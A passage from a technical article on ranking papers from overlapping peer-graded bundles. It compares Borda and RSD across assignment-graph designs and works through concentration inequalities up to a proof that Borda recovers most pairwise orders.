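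The same reasoning explains how the error shrinks as the bundle size k grows. The score gap between two distant papers grows like k². Without overlap, the standard deviation grows like k, so the error should fall like 1/k. In complete graphs, the standard deviation grows like k^(3/2), so the error should fall like 1/√k. The simulated errors follow this pattern. On the girth-6 design, Borda gets 16.8, 7.9 and 3.4 per cent of pairs wrong for k = 3, 6 and 12, so doubling k slightly more than halves the error. On complete graphs it gets 26.9, 18.4 and 12.7 per cent wrong, so each doubling divides the error by about 1.45, close to √2.

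Random graphs do almost as well as graphs of girth 6, although they practically never have girth 6 themselves. *On the Tanner Graph Cycle Distribution of Random LDPC* (Dehghan and Banihashemi, 2017) studies the same kind of graph for error-correcting codes. It shows that the expected number of cycles of length 4 in a large random k-regular graph approaches (k − 1)⁴/4, which does not depend on n. Each such cycle means that two graders compare the same pair of items. For k = 6 the limit is about 156 cycles. A class of 1,023 makes 15,345 comparisons, so only about 1 per cent of them repeat an earlier one, and in a class of 10,000 the share would be 0.1 per cent. For k = 12 the formula gives 3,660 cycles among some 70,000 comparisons, or 5 per cent, and random graphs do slightly worse, at 96.3 against 96.6.

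Giving every item the same number of appearances matters more than avoiding the last few repeats. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) tested designs for language models that rank documents in overlapping blocks. One simulation had 100 items, 20 blocks of 10 and an error-free ranker. Dedov used the best merging rule for each design and scored the results by nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the top ten places are filled.

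| Design | nDCG@10 | Pairs that meet |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns of a 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 18.2% |
| Random blocks, each item twice | 0.75 | 17.3% |
| Sliding window along the list | 0.68 | not reported |
| Independently drawn random blocks | 0.62 | 16.7% |

The grid design, in which no two items share more than one block, scored only 0.01 higher than random blocks in which every item appeared equally often. Independently drawn blocks did much worse because, on average, 12 of the 100 items appeared in no block, so a merging rule had no information about where to place them.

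### Why Borda does not need a connected graph

In the girth-6 simulation at k = 6, the class consists of 33 groups with no comparisons between them. Borda still recovers 92.1 per cent of the pairs, slightly more than on random graphs, where chains of comparisons connect the class. Random placement makes each group a fair sample of the class, so a paper that beats all 30 others in its group is probably among the best few per cent overall, even without any link to the other groups.

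RSD relies on chains of comparisons instead. Under perfect grading it never copies a false relation, so all its errors come from guessing the pairs that no chain connects. In the girth-6 design, no chain runs from one group to another, and pairs within a group make up only 3 per cent of all pairs. Caragiannis and colleagues say RSD does poorly because it orders each pair from different groups correctly with probability 1/2.

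That would give 51.5 per cent, but the simulations gave 72.7. The difference arises because RSD picks an undecided pair, orders it by a coin flip and then adds everything that follows by transitivity. For example, paper A might be near the top of one group and paper B near the bottom of another. If a coin flip puts any paper that A beat above any paper that beat B, then A must rank above B, which is usually the right order. Many pairs can have this effect, because A beat most of its group and B lost to most of its own. The wrong order follows only if a coin flip puts one of the few papers that B beat above one of the few that beat A. The guesses therefore favour the right order on balance, but they are still much less accurate than comparing the two papers' positions.

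On random graphs, RSD trails Borda up to k = 4 and leads from k = 5, where it recovers 92.0 per cent against Borda's 90.4. A rough calculation shows why. Let q = k(k − 1)/(n − 1) be the chance that two given papers are ranked together, and treat these events as independent. For two papers with m others between them in the true order, the expected number of chains that settle their order is q(1 + q)^m, since each paper in between may or may not be a link in the chain. With 1,023 papers and k = 6, q is about 0.029.

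| Papers in between | Expected chains, k = 6 | Expected chains, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 170 | 0.04 |

At k = 6, RSD can settle nearly all distant pairs with certainty, whereas Borda can get a distant pair wrong if one of the papers was compared with unusually strong or weak ones. At k = 3, RSD has to guess most pairs. The calculation also shows that the useful chains are long, since for papers 200 places apart the expected number of chains with a single paper in the middle is 0.2. This is consistent with the difficulty Caragiannis and colleagues had in proving anything about RSD. They could give guarantees for graphs in which one intermediate paper connects every pair, but such graphs need a k that grows strongly with n. Based on their simulations, they conjecture that RSD's error falls like 1/k², compared with 1/k for Borda.

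Other rules that account for an item's opponents can also beat Borda when workers make no mistakes. In Dedov's grid design, ranking items by win rate, which is equivalent to Borda here, scored 0.68. PageRank, which gives an item more credit for beating items that themselves do well, scored the 0.76 shown in the table. Like RSD, PageRank needs a connected graph for this, because it cannot pass credit between separate groups.

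### Building an assignment

Caragiannis and colleagues recommend a random graph for a class that grades itself. The organiser lists every student-paper pair, leaving out those that match students with their own papers. A program then draws a random perfect matching from the list, which gives each student one paper and each paper one student. It removes the drawn pairs from the list and repeats the draw until each student has k papers. Hall's theorem guarantees that a perfect matching exists at every draw, because every student and every paper appear in the same number of remaining pairs.

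Dedov describes a simpler method, in which the organiser shuffles the list of papers k times, joins the shuffled lists end to end and cuts the result into bundles of k. For 1,000 papers and k = 6, the combined list has 6,000 entries and yields 1,000 bundles. Four of these straddle the join between two shuffles, and the organiser must check that none of the four contains the same paper twice. If the bundles then go to students at random, about six students will receive their own paper. Each can swap whole bundles with another student without changing which papers are compared.

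Placing students in random order around a circle guarantees an assignment graph of girth 6 if each student grades the papers of the people 1, 2, 5, 11, 13 and 18 places further on and the class has at least 35 students. Nobody grades their own paper, and because the 15 differences between the offsets are distinct, two papers share at most one grader. Offsets 1 and 2 make each student compare two adjacent papers, so the comparisons connect the whole class, unlike those in the separate copies used in the simulations.

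If the number of workers is not fixed, the organiser can also choose the bundle size. With 6,000 readings, workers can rank 1,000 bundles of six, which gives 15,000 comparisons, or 500 bundles of twelve, which gives 33,000. In Dedov's simulations, larger bundles improved the ranking much more than additional bundles did.

This advantage assumes that workers rank a long list as well as a short one, which is doubtful even for language models. Dedov had gpt-4.1-mini rank 1,000 shuffled search results. Given all of them in one list, it scored an nDCG@10 of 57.7 out of 100. Given blocks of 100, with each result in three blocks, it scored 70.9 and took 8 seconds instead of 21. On eight other collections, the average score was 51.4 with blocks of 10 and two appearances per document, and 49.9 with blocks of 20 and four appearances. The smaller blocks were clearly better on only two of the eight collections,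 and one of those accounts for almost all of the difference in averages.

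## Bounded differences and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality

Simulations show how well each design does for the class sizes tested. A proof for every class size needs a concentration inequality, which here is an upper limit on the chance that random assignment reverses a given pair. With bundles of six, for example, the 300th of 1,000 papers scores on average 12 points more than the 700th, and the proof has to limit the chance that the draw of opponents erases that lead. Caragiannis and colleagues use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which extends a simpler result about sums of independent terms.

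### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the simpler result in 1963, in a paper reprinted as *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994). Let X₁, …, Xₘ be independent random quantities, let Xᵢ always lie between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let S be their sum, with average value E[S]. Then for any t > 0,

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

The same limit holds for the chance that S falls t or more below its average.

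Suppose the 300th paper meets 30 opponents, each drawn independently from the whole class. It beats each with probability about 0.7, so it wins 21 comparisons on average. Each comparison adds 0 or 1, so the sum of squared ranges is 30. The chance of winning 15 or fewer, six below the average, is therefore at most exp(−72/30), or 9.1 per cent. The exact probability is 1.7 per cent. At 12 below the average, the bound drops to 0.007 per cent, because doubling the deviation multiplies the exponent by four.

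Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the terms be independent and have bounded ranges. Their distributions can be skewed and can differ from term to term. When only the ranges are known, there is little room to improve the bound. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995.

### Why a dealt bundle breaks the assumption

Borda scores under random placement are not sums of independent terms, so the formula can give false bounds. The error is clearest in the complete design, where the 300th paper's 30 comparisons are against only five opponents, each met six times. The paper wins 15 or fewer comparisons whenever it beats at most two of the five, which happens 16 per cent of the time, so the 9.1 per cent bound is wrong. The correct calculation uses five terms, each with a range of 6, which makes the sum of squared ranges 180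 and the bound 67 per cent.

Dealing without replacement creates a second dependence. If the first opponent is better than the 300th paper, then 298 of the remaining 998 papers are better, instead of 299 of 999. Hoeffding had already shown that his bound still holds for the wins of a single paper, because drawing a better paper now leaves fewer to draw later. *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement* (Serfling, 1974) tightened the bound. For m draws from n items, Serfling's version multiplies the sum of squared ranges by 1 − (m − 1)/n. With 30 opponents out of 999, the factor is 0.97, and the bound falls from 9.1 to 8.4 per cent.

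Ranking two papers requires the difference between their scores, and the same dependence can make a large difference more likely than Hoeffding's bound permits. Suppose papers A and B face two opponents, a strong one that beats both and a weak one that loses to both. The organiser randomly assigns one opponent to each paper. The paper that gets the weak opponent wins by one point, so A leads by a point with probability 1/2, but Hoeffding's formula would give at most exp(−1), or 37 per cent. The formula fails here because a good draw for A is also a bad draw for B, and both effects widen A's lead. *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables* (Barber, 2024) uses this case to show that the bound for independent terms can fail when some terms count positively and others negatively.

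The failure is large for two opponents and tiny for a thousand. Barber proved that the bound holds for any weights if the sum of squares is multiplied by 1 + (H − 1)/(n − H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This factor is 2 for n = 2 and 1.0065 for n = 1,000. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables*, lowered the factor to about 1 + 3/(2n), or 1.0015 for n = 1,000, and proved that no valid factor can be smaller than about 1 + 1/n.

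These results cover sums in which each item has a fixed value and each place in the design has a fixed weight. The difference between two Borda scores does not quite have this form. Suppose A is better than B. A paper worse than both adds a point to A's lead if it meets A and subtracts one if it meets B. A paper ranked between them adds a point if it meets A but changes nothing if it meets B. No choice of fixed values and weights gives both patterns, so a proof needs a method that works for any function of the deal.

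### Revealing the inputs one at a time

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose next value, given everything so far, equals the present one on average. A gambler's balance in a game of fair coin tosses is a martingale whatever stakes she chooses. According to Zhao's lecture notes, *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, the word once meant the betting strategy of doubling the stake until the first win.

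Any quantity W that depends on random inputs X₁, …, Xₘ gives rise to a martingale. Let Z₀ = E[W] be its average before anyone has seen an input, and let

Zᵢ = E[W | X₁, …, Xᵢ]

be its average once the first i inputs are known. This is the Doob martingale, named after the probabilist Joseph Doob. It behaves like a forecast that starts at the plain average and ends at the true value of W. The forecast cannot drift in a predictable direction, because a predictable change would already be part of it. The inputs do not have to be independent, so the method suits a deal of papers.

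Consider a deck of three red and three black cards and a hand of three. In peer grading, the deck could be the six other papers in a class of seven, the hand the opponents of the fourth-best paper, and the red cards the papers it beats. W is the number of red cards in the hand. After i cards, r of them red, the forecast is

Zᵢ = r + (3 − i)(3 − r)/(6 − i),

since each card still to come is red with probability (3 − r)/(6 − i). The table gives every possible forecast and how it moves with the next card, with the probability of each move in brackets.

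| Cards seen | Red so far | Forecast | Next card red | Next card black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.3 (1/2) | −0.3 (1/2) |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | +0.45 (2/5) | −0.3 (3/5) |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.3 (3/5) | −0.45 (2/5) |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | +0.75 (1/4) | −0.25 (3/4) |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 (1/2) | −0.5 (1/2) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 (3/4) | −0.75 (1/4) |

In every row, the two moves average to zero. The first card moves the forecast by only 0.3, because drawing a red card makes later red cards less likely. The last card can move it by 0.75, because no later card can offset it. If the hand held all six cards, the forecast would stay at 3 throughout. The same is true of the fourth-best paper in the seven-item design, which meets every other paper once, without any randomness.

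### The inequality and its proof

Suppose that a martingale Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₘ never moves by more than cᵢ at step i. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality then limits how far it can stray from its start:

P(Zₘ − Z₀ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2Σcᵢ²)),

with the same limit for a fall of t or more. In the card game the largest moves are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.75, and their squares add up to 0.855. A hand of three red cards lies 1.5 above the average, so its probability is at most exp(−2.25/1.71), or 27 per cent. The exact probability is 1 in 20.

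The proof starts by choosing any number s > 0 and looking at exp(s(Zₘ − Z₀)) instead of Zₘ − Z₀. The probability that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level (Markov's inequality). Hence

P(Zₘ − Z₀ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st) · E[exp(s(Zₘ − Z₀))].

The exponential turns the sum of the steps into a product, so it is enough to bound the average of exp(sD) for a single step D. Given the past, D averages zero and lies between −c and c. The curve exp(sx) bends upwards, so between −c and c it stays below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

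exp(sx) ≤ cosh(sc) + (x/c) · sinh(sc).

Averaging over D removes the last term, because D averages zero. This leaves cosh(sc), which is the average of exp(sD) when D is −c or c with equal probability, the most spread-out step possible. A term-by-term comparison of power series shows that cosh(y) ≤ exp(y²/2), so each step contributes a factor of at most exp(s²c²/2).

To combine the steps, take the last one first. Whatever happened earlier, averaging over the last step costs at most a factor of exp(s²cₘ²/2). The step before it then becomes the last, and the same argument applies again, all the way back to Z₀. With C = Σcᵢ², the result is

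P(Zₘ − Z₀ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st + s²C/2).

This holds for every s, so we can choose s = t/C, which minimizes the right-hand side and gives exp(−t²/(2C)). For the three red cards, s is 1.5/0.855, or about 1.75.

The argument requires only that each step average zero given the past, not that the steps be independent. *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables* (Azuma, 1967) uses the same straight-line comparison to prove theorems about how such sums behave in the long run.

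### The size of a step and its range

A second version of the inequality uses the range of each step instead of its largest size. Suppose that, given the past, the possible values of Zᵢ fill an interval of length at most cᵢ. Then

P(Zₘ − Z₀ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

The interval containing each step can depend on earlier steps, but the bound on its length must be fixed in advance. In the card game, the second step lies between −0.3 and +0.45 after a red card and between −0.45 and +0.3 after a black one, so the interval has length 0.75 in both cases. Only the single-step bound in the proof changes. By Hoeffding's lemma, if D averages zero and lies in an interval of length ℓ, the average of exp(sD) is at most exp(s²ℓ²/8).

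For the same c, the exponents 2t²/Σc² and t²/(2Σc²) differ by a factor of four because c is the range of a step in the first and its maximum size in the second. A step of size at most c lies in an interval of length 2c, and substituting 2c for c in the first exponent gives the second. A step with range c can be larger than c/2. For example, moves of +0.45 and −0.3 have a range of 0.75, and 0.45 is more than half of that. The steps in the card game have ranges of 0.6, 0.75 and 1, and the table compares the bounds on the probability of three red cards.

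| Method | Sum of squares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Step ranges, range formula | 1.92 | 9.6% |
| Serfling's bound | 2.00 | 10.5% |
| Hoeffding's bound for independent draws | 3.00 | 22.3% |
| Largest steps, absolute formula | 0.855 | 26.8% |
| Step ranges, absolute formula | 1.92 | 55.7% |
| Exact probability | | 5.0% |

The first and fifth rows use the same numbers, and the first row's bound, 0.096, is the fourth power of the fifth's, 0.557. Both bounds are valid, but the fifth ignores most of what is known about the steps. Such weaker versions are common in print. *Improving R(3,k) in just two bites*, a 2025 combinatorics paper, lists a range-type inequality with the weaker exponent. Zhao advises readers not to care about the constant, which makes sense when only the rate of growth matters. For someone who wants a guarantee for bundles of six, the factor of four in the exponent gives the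 same error probability at half the deviation.

### Independent inputs

If the inputs are independent, there is no need to work out the forecasts. Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989, also known as the bounded differences inequality, covers any function f of independent inputs X₁, …, Xₘ. If replacing the i-th input alone never changes f by more than cᵢ, then

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

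This follows from the range version of Azuma-Hoeffding. Once the first i − 1 inputs are fixed, the later inputs have the same distribution whatever the value of the i-th, because they are independent of it. For each outcome of the later inputs, changing the i-th input changes the result by at most cᵢ, so it also changes the average by at most cᵢ. The forecast therefore has a range of at most cᵢ. This argument fails in the card game because the colour of one card changes the odds for the rest.

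Dedov's simulation draws 20 blocks independently, each with 10 of the 100 items, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to the number of items that appear in no block. Replacing one block changes that number by at most 10, so the sum of the squared changes is at most 20 × 10² = 2,000. The probability that the number exceeds its average by 25 or more is therefore at most exp(−2 × 25²/2,000), or about 54 per cent.

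Tracking the forecast after each block gives a tighter bound. Zhao makes the general point that an input with a large effect in the worst case may have a small effect when averaged over the random inputs that follow. Each later block misses any given item with probability 0.9, so if M items are still missing after i blocks, the forecast is M × 0.9^(20 − i). The first block always covers ten new items, so it does not change the forecast. For i ≥ 2, block i covers between 0 and 10 new items, and the resulting change in the forecast has a range of at most 10 × 0.9^(20 − i). The squares of these ranges add up to at most 517, which lowers the bound from 54 to 9 per cent.

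### Random orders

McDiarmid's condition does not make sense for a random placement of items. Two items cannot occupy the same place, so at least two positions have to change at once, as *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) explains for permutations in general.

One way around this is to consider swaps. *Rotating Walks, Derandomized Squares, and Permutation Conjugated Walks* (2026) gives a bound for functions of a random order of n items. If swapping two items changes the function by at most L, the probability that it deviates from its mean by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−t²/(2(n − 1)L²)). In a design where no two papers meet more than once, a swap changes the 300th paper's total wins by at most 1. With the other 999 papers in random order, the bound on the probability of a deviation of 6 or more is 196 per cent, which is vacuous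 (true but uninformative). The bound allows for a change at each of 998 places, although only 30 hold opponents.

Another way is to generate the random order from independent choices, as the Knuth shuffle does with n − 1 random swaps. *The Asymptotics of Difference Systems of Sets for Synchronization and Phase Detection* (2024) shows that changing one swap changes at most three positions in the final order, so McDiarmid's inequality can be used. However, the sum of squares in the bound still has a term for every swap unless one shows that most swaps cannot affect the quantity being bounded.

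The Doob martingale avoids the problem by revealing only the papers that matter. For the wins of the 300th paper, this takes 30 steps, each with a range slightly below 1, and gives a limit of 8.4 per cent, the same as Serfling's. Caragiannis and colleagues use this method for the difference between two Borda scores.

### What the range leaves out

The bounds so far depend on how far the terms or steps can move, not how often they do. Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026) start from this weakness in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*. A term with a given range has the largest variance when it takes each endpoint with probability 1/2, and Hoeffding's exponent matches that of a normal distribution with this variance.

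This loosens the bound only slightly for a paper in the middle of the class. The 300th paper's comparisons each have a variance of 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. For a paper that beats 99 per cent of the class, the variance is only 0.0099. Its chance of losing 6 or more of 30 independent comparisons is about one in two million, but Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 11 per cent.

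Bernstein's inequality brings in the variance. If V is the variance of the sum and no term can exceed its own average by more than M, then

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2(V + Mt/3))).

Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of 0.06 per cent for the top paper, but it is not always tighter than Hoeffding's. The 300th paper wins 15 or fewer comparisons when it loses 15 or more. A loss counts as 1 and the average is 0.3, so each loss exceeds the average by M = 0.7. Bernstein's bound is then 9.7 per cent and Hoeffding's is 9.1, because the term Mt/3 adds slightly more to Bernstein's denominator than the smaller variance removes.

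Barber also proved a Bernstein-type bound for weighted sums of items drawn without replacement, with a correction to the variance that shrinks as the number of items grows. For 1,000 items, the correction is still about two thirds as large as the top paper's variance, so much of the gain from a small variance is lost. Esposito and colleagues obtained sharper bounds for sums of independent yes-or-no trials, but they gave a counterexample showing that the central inequality of their method fails for general functions.

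Freedman's inequality, which David Freedman published in 1975, is the counterpart of Bernstein's for martingales. M becomes the largest upward step, and V becomes the sum of the variances of the steps, each calculated given the past. That sum can be random, so one needs a limit that it never exceeds. In the 20-block example, the number of new items in a block has a variance of at most 2.27. After scaling by the factors 0.9^(20 − i), the variances add up to at most 11.7, and no upward step exceeds 9. The chance that 25 more items than average are missing is then at most 2.7 per cent, compared with 9 per cent from the ranges and 54 per cent from McDiarmid's inequality. The true chance is far smaller, since the standard deviation of the number of missing items is only 2.7.

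## The proof that Borda recovers most pairs

Caragiannis and colleagues apply the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality to the difference between two papers' Borda scores, in what they believe is the first use of martingales in social choice, the theory of voting rules. Their theorem assumes perfect grading and a k-regular assignment graph on which the organiser places the items at random. The bundle size k must be at least 3, and n must be at least 3k(k − 1) + 2. The expected recovered fraction is then

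- at least 1 − O(1/k) if the graph has girth at least 6, and
- at least 1 − O(1/√k) for every k-regular graph.

Here O(1/k) means at most c/k, where the constant c does not depend on k or n. The proof gives c = 16√(3π), about 49, in the first case and c = 48√(2π), about 120, in the second. The condition on class size is mild, since bundles of six need only 92 papers and a class of 1,000 can use bundles of up to 18.

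The proof takes one pair of papers, computes the better paper's average lead, and bounds the chance that random placement eliminates it. It then averages over all pairs.

### The average lead of the better paper

Let paper A have true rank r and paper B true rank q, with r < q, so that A is better. Suppose the random placement has put A and B in two particular places on the graph, and let λ be their overlap there. The other n − 2 papers fill the remaining places in random order.

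A paper's score is its k appearances plus its wins. A takes part in k(k − 1) comparisons and wins all λ of those against B. In each of the others it meets a random one of the n − 2 remaining papers, of which n − r − 1 are worse than A. Its expected score is therefore

k + λ + (k(k − 1) − λ) · (n − r − 1)/(n − 2).

B loses its λ comparisons with A, and n − q of the remaining papers are worse than B, so its expected score is

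k + (k(k − 1) − λ) · (n − q)/(n − 2).

Subtracting gives the score gap for these two places:

E = (k(k − 1) − λ) · (q − r − 1)/(n − 2) + λ.

When A and B are the 300th and 600th of 1,000 papers and each student ranks six, the expected gap between their Borda scores is 30 × 299/998 = 8.99 points if no student ranks both, and 29 × 299/998 + 1 = 9.69 points if one student does. The second gap is larger because a direct comparison adds a whole point, while the two comparisons with other papers that it replaces, one for A and one for B, add only 0.3 points on average.

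### Which papers can change the lead

Only papers that share a bundle with A or B affect the two scores. Call them companions. For a companion z, let a be the number of students who rank both z and A, and let b be the number who rank both z and B. Write [z worse than A] for a quantity that is 1 if z is worse than A and 0 if it is not. The difference between the scores of A and B is then

W = λ + Σ ( a · [z worse than A] − b · [z worse than B] ),

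where the sum runs over all companions.

The formula also covers a companion that one student ranks together with both A and B. If the companion is worse than both, A and B each gain a point and the lead does not change. If its rank is between theirs, only A gains a point.

There are at most 2k(k − 1) companions, or 60 for bundles of six, regardless of class size. Their ranks are not independent, because no two papers can have the same rank, so the proof uses a martingale.

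### Revealing the companions one by one

The martingale is the conditional expectation of W as the companions' true ranks are revealed one at a time, in any order. It starts at the gap E and ends at W.

Each new rank changes the forecast in two ways. It settles the new companion's own comparisons with A and B, and it removes one rank from the pool for the companions still to come. Suppose M ranks remain in the pool before the i-th companion z, so that M = n − i − 1, and suppose a share p of them are worse than A. If z turns out to be worse than A, the chance that any later companion is worse than A falls by (1 − p)/(M − 1). If z turns out to be better, the chance rises by p/(M − 1). Both cases fit the single expression

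−([z worse than A] − p)/(M − 1).

The same holds for B, with s for the share of remaining ranks that are worse than B. Let S(A) be the sum of a over all later companions and S(B) the sum of b. The forecast then moves by

(a − S(A)/(M − 1)) · ([z worse than A] − p) − (b − S(B)/(M − 1)) · ([z worse than B] − s).

The table shows the first step for the 300th and 600th papers when no student ranks both. In the last column, one student ranks the companion with A and another ranks it with B.

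| Companion's true rank | Probability | Meets only A | Meets only B | Meets both, once each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 299 | 30.0% | −0.69 | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| 301 to 599 | 30.0% | +0.28 | +0.38 | +0.68 |
| 601 to 1,000 | 40.1% | +0.31 | −0.59 | −0.29 |

In each column, the probability-weighted average of the moves is zero, as a martingale requires. A paper that meets only A raises the forecast slightly more if it is also worse than B (+0.31 instead of +0.28), because it then takes a rank that one of B's companions could have had, which slightly lowers B's expected score.

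The inequality requires a bound on the size of each step that holds for any earlier ranks. An item's overlaps add up to k(k − 1), so S(A) is at most k(k − 1). At most 2k(k − 1) companions have been revealed, so M − 1 = n − i − 2 is at least n − 2k(k − 1) − 2, which is at least k(k − 1) because n ≥ 3k(k − 1) + 2. The fraction S(A)/(M − 1) is therefore between 0 and 1. The proof needs the condition on class size only here.

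It follows that the first bracket, a − S(A)/(M − 1), lies between −1 and a, so its size is at most a or 1, whichever is larger. The second bracket obeys the same limit with b in place of a. Each bracket is multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The forecast therefore moves by at most

max(a, 1) + max(b, 1) ≤ 2(a + b),

where the last inequality holds because every companion meets A or B at least once. For the three columns of the table, the limits are 2, 2 and 4.

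### The chance that the lead disappears

Borda puts B above A, or ties them, only if W is zero or negative. The martingale must then have fallen from E by at least E. With the step limits 2(a + b), the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives

P(W ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−E² / (2θ)), where θ = 4 Σ (a + b)².

Thus θ is the sum of the squared step limits. The formula counts every tie as an error. Random tie-breaking would get half of the ties right, so the bound remains valid.

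For the 300th and 600th papers, suppose that the graph has girth at least 6, that no student ranks both papers, and that they have no companions in common. There are then 60 companions with a step limit of 2 each, and θ = 60 × 4 = 240. The bound is

exp(−8.99² / 480) = 0.845,

so the 600th paper ties or beats the 300th with probability at most 84.5 per cent. The actual probability is about 1 per cent. If one student ranks both papers, the four other papers in that bundle have a step limit of 4 and θ rises to 264. But the gap is also larger, and the bound falls slightly, to 83.7 per cent.

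A bound of 84.5 per cent is no use to anyone, since a coin flip does better. It improves quickly with the bundle size, however. For a pair with no overlap and no common companions, the exponent E²/(2θ) equals k(k − 1)y²/16, where

y = (q − r − 1)/(n − 2)

is roughly the distance between the two papers as a share of the class. Larger bundles raise the exponent by the square of k.

### Why repeated companions hurt

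In the complete design, where groups of k students all rank the same k papers, two papers from different groups have the same expected gap as before. But A now has only k − 1 companions and meets each of them k times. With bundles of six, learning that one companion is better than A settles six comparisons at once, all of them against A. The step limit is 2 × 6 = 12. Ten such companions give

θ = 10 × 144 = 1,440,

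six times the value of 240 for girth 6.

Both designs use the same total number of comparisons. Six separate companions have squared step limits that add up to 6 × 4 = 24, whereas one companion met six times has a squared limit of 144. Separate companions can also offset one another, because a strong one may come with a weak one, which is impossible when A meets the same companion six times.

The next table gives the bound on P(W ≤ 0) for the 3,000th and 6,000th of 10,000 papers, first when the design has girth 6 and the two papers have no common companions, then when the design is complete and the two papers are in different groups.

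| k | Girth 6 | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.5% | 97.2% |
| 12 | 47.6% | 94.0% |
| 24 | 4.5% | 87.9% |
| 48 | 0.0003% | 76.8% |

In the complete design the exponent is (k − 1)y²/16, which grows linearly in k rather than quadratically. To match the bound for girth 6 and k = 24, the complete design would need bundles of 553 and a correspondingly larger class. The actual error probability is also worse, not only the bound. With bundles of six, the chance of a tie or a reversal for this pair is about 25 per cent in the complete design, against 1 per cent for girth 6.

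A girth of at least 6 ensures that a and b never exceed 1, but A and B can still share companions. A shared companion has a step limit of 4 and adds 16 to θ, whereas two separate companions would add 8 in total. This is why θ can reach 480 for bundles of six. The extra 8 is pessimistic, because the table of first steps shows that the forecast moves no further for a shared companion than for a separate one. A shared companion's effects on A and B partly cancel, but the limit 2(a + b) adds them as if they always reinforced each other.

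### From one pair to the whole ranking

The remaining work is to average the bound over all pairs of ranks and all pairs of places. For two places with overlap λ, define

β = (k(k − 1) − λ)/√(2θ) and δ = λ/√(2θ).

The score gap divided by √(2θ) is then βy + δ, and the bound becomes exp(−(βy + δ)²).

A class of n papers has n − d pairs whose ranks differ by d, so close pairs are more common than distant ones. In a large class, the distance y of a random pair has density 2(1 − y) on the interval from 0 to 1. For the two given places, the expected share of wrong pairs is therefore at most

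2 ∫₀¹ (1 − y) · exp(−(βy + δ)²) dy.

Caragiannis and colleagues replace the sum over rank distances with this integral, treating it as an upper bound, but the sum can exceed the integral by at most about 2/n of all pairs. Since n is more than 3k(k − 1), this excess is below 1/k² and does not affect the theorem.

To evaluate the integral, substitute t = βy + δ. Then dy = dt/β and 1 − y = (β + δ − t)/β, which is at most (β + δ)/β because t is never negative. The area under exp(−t²) from zero to infinity is √π/2, so the integral is at most

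(β + δ)/β² · √π/2.

Two simplifications remove λ. In the numerator, the two λ terms cancel, and β + δ = k(k − 1)/√(2θ). In the denominator, λ is at most k, so β is at least k(k − 2)/√(2θ). Putting both in, and restoring the factor 2, limits the expected share of wrong pairs for these two places to

√(2π) · (k − 1)/(k(k − 2)²) · √θ.

The division by (k − 2)² explains why k must be at least 3.

Each ordered pair of places is equally likely to hold A and B. Averaging over them replaces √θ by its mean, which Caragiannis and colleagues call η(G) for an assignment graph G. The result is

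expected recovered fraction ≥ 1 − √(2π) · (k − 1)/(k(k − 2)²) · η(G).

For large k, the error is at most about 2.5 η(G)/k². The k² comes from the score gap, and η(G) measures how much randomness in the placement can disturb that gap.

The bound does not depend on class size because both the gap and the disturbance depend on proportions. The 300th and 600th of 1,000 papers have almost the same expected gap as the 3,000th and 6,000th of 10,000, and at most 60 companions can disturb it in either case, so the bound is 84.5 per cent for both pairs. A larger class contains more papers that are too close to a given paper to separate from it, but they make up the same share of the class. Under girth 6, 1/β is about 4/k, and the proof guarantees little about pairs closer together than that share of the class.

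### How large η(G) can be

The last step bounds η(G) for the two kinds of graph. Caragiannis and colleagues add up the largest contribution each edge can make to θ and find that θ is at most 16k(k − 1) for graphs of girth 6 and at most 8k(k − 1)(4k − 3) for any k-regular graph.

A shorter argument gives the same limit for girth 6 and a smaller one in general. For any two numbers, (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², so

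θ ≤ 8 Σa² + 8 Σb².

The sum of a over all companions is at most k(k − 1). Under girth 6, a is 0 or 1 and equals its own square, so Σa² is at most k(k − 1) too. The same is true of b, so θ ≤ 16k(k − 1) and

η(G) ≤ 4√(k(k − 1)) < 4k.

In an arbitrary graph a can be as large as k. Then a² ≤ k · a, and Σa² is at most k²(k − 1). This gives θ ≤ 16k²(k − 1) and

η(G) ≤ 4k√(k − 1) < 4k^(3/2).

Dividing by k² leaves an error of order 1/k for girth 6 and of order 1/√k in general, which proves the theorem.

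For bundles of six, we can compute θ directly in the two grouped designs from the simulations. One design splits about 1,000 papers into groups of 31 in which every pair of papers shares one bundle, and the other splits them into groups of six.

| Design | θ, papers in different groups | θ, papers in the same group | η(G) | Limit from the shorter argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 31, girth 6 | 240 | 464 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
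| Groups of six, complete | 1,440 | 2,304 | 38.0 | 53.7 |

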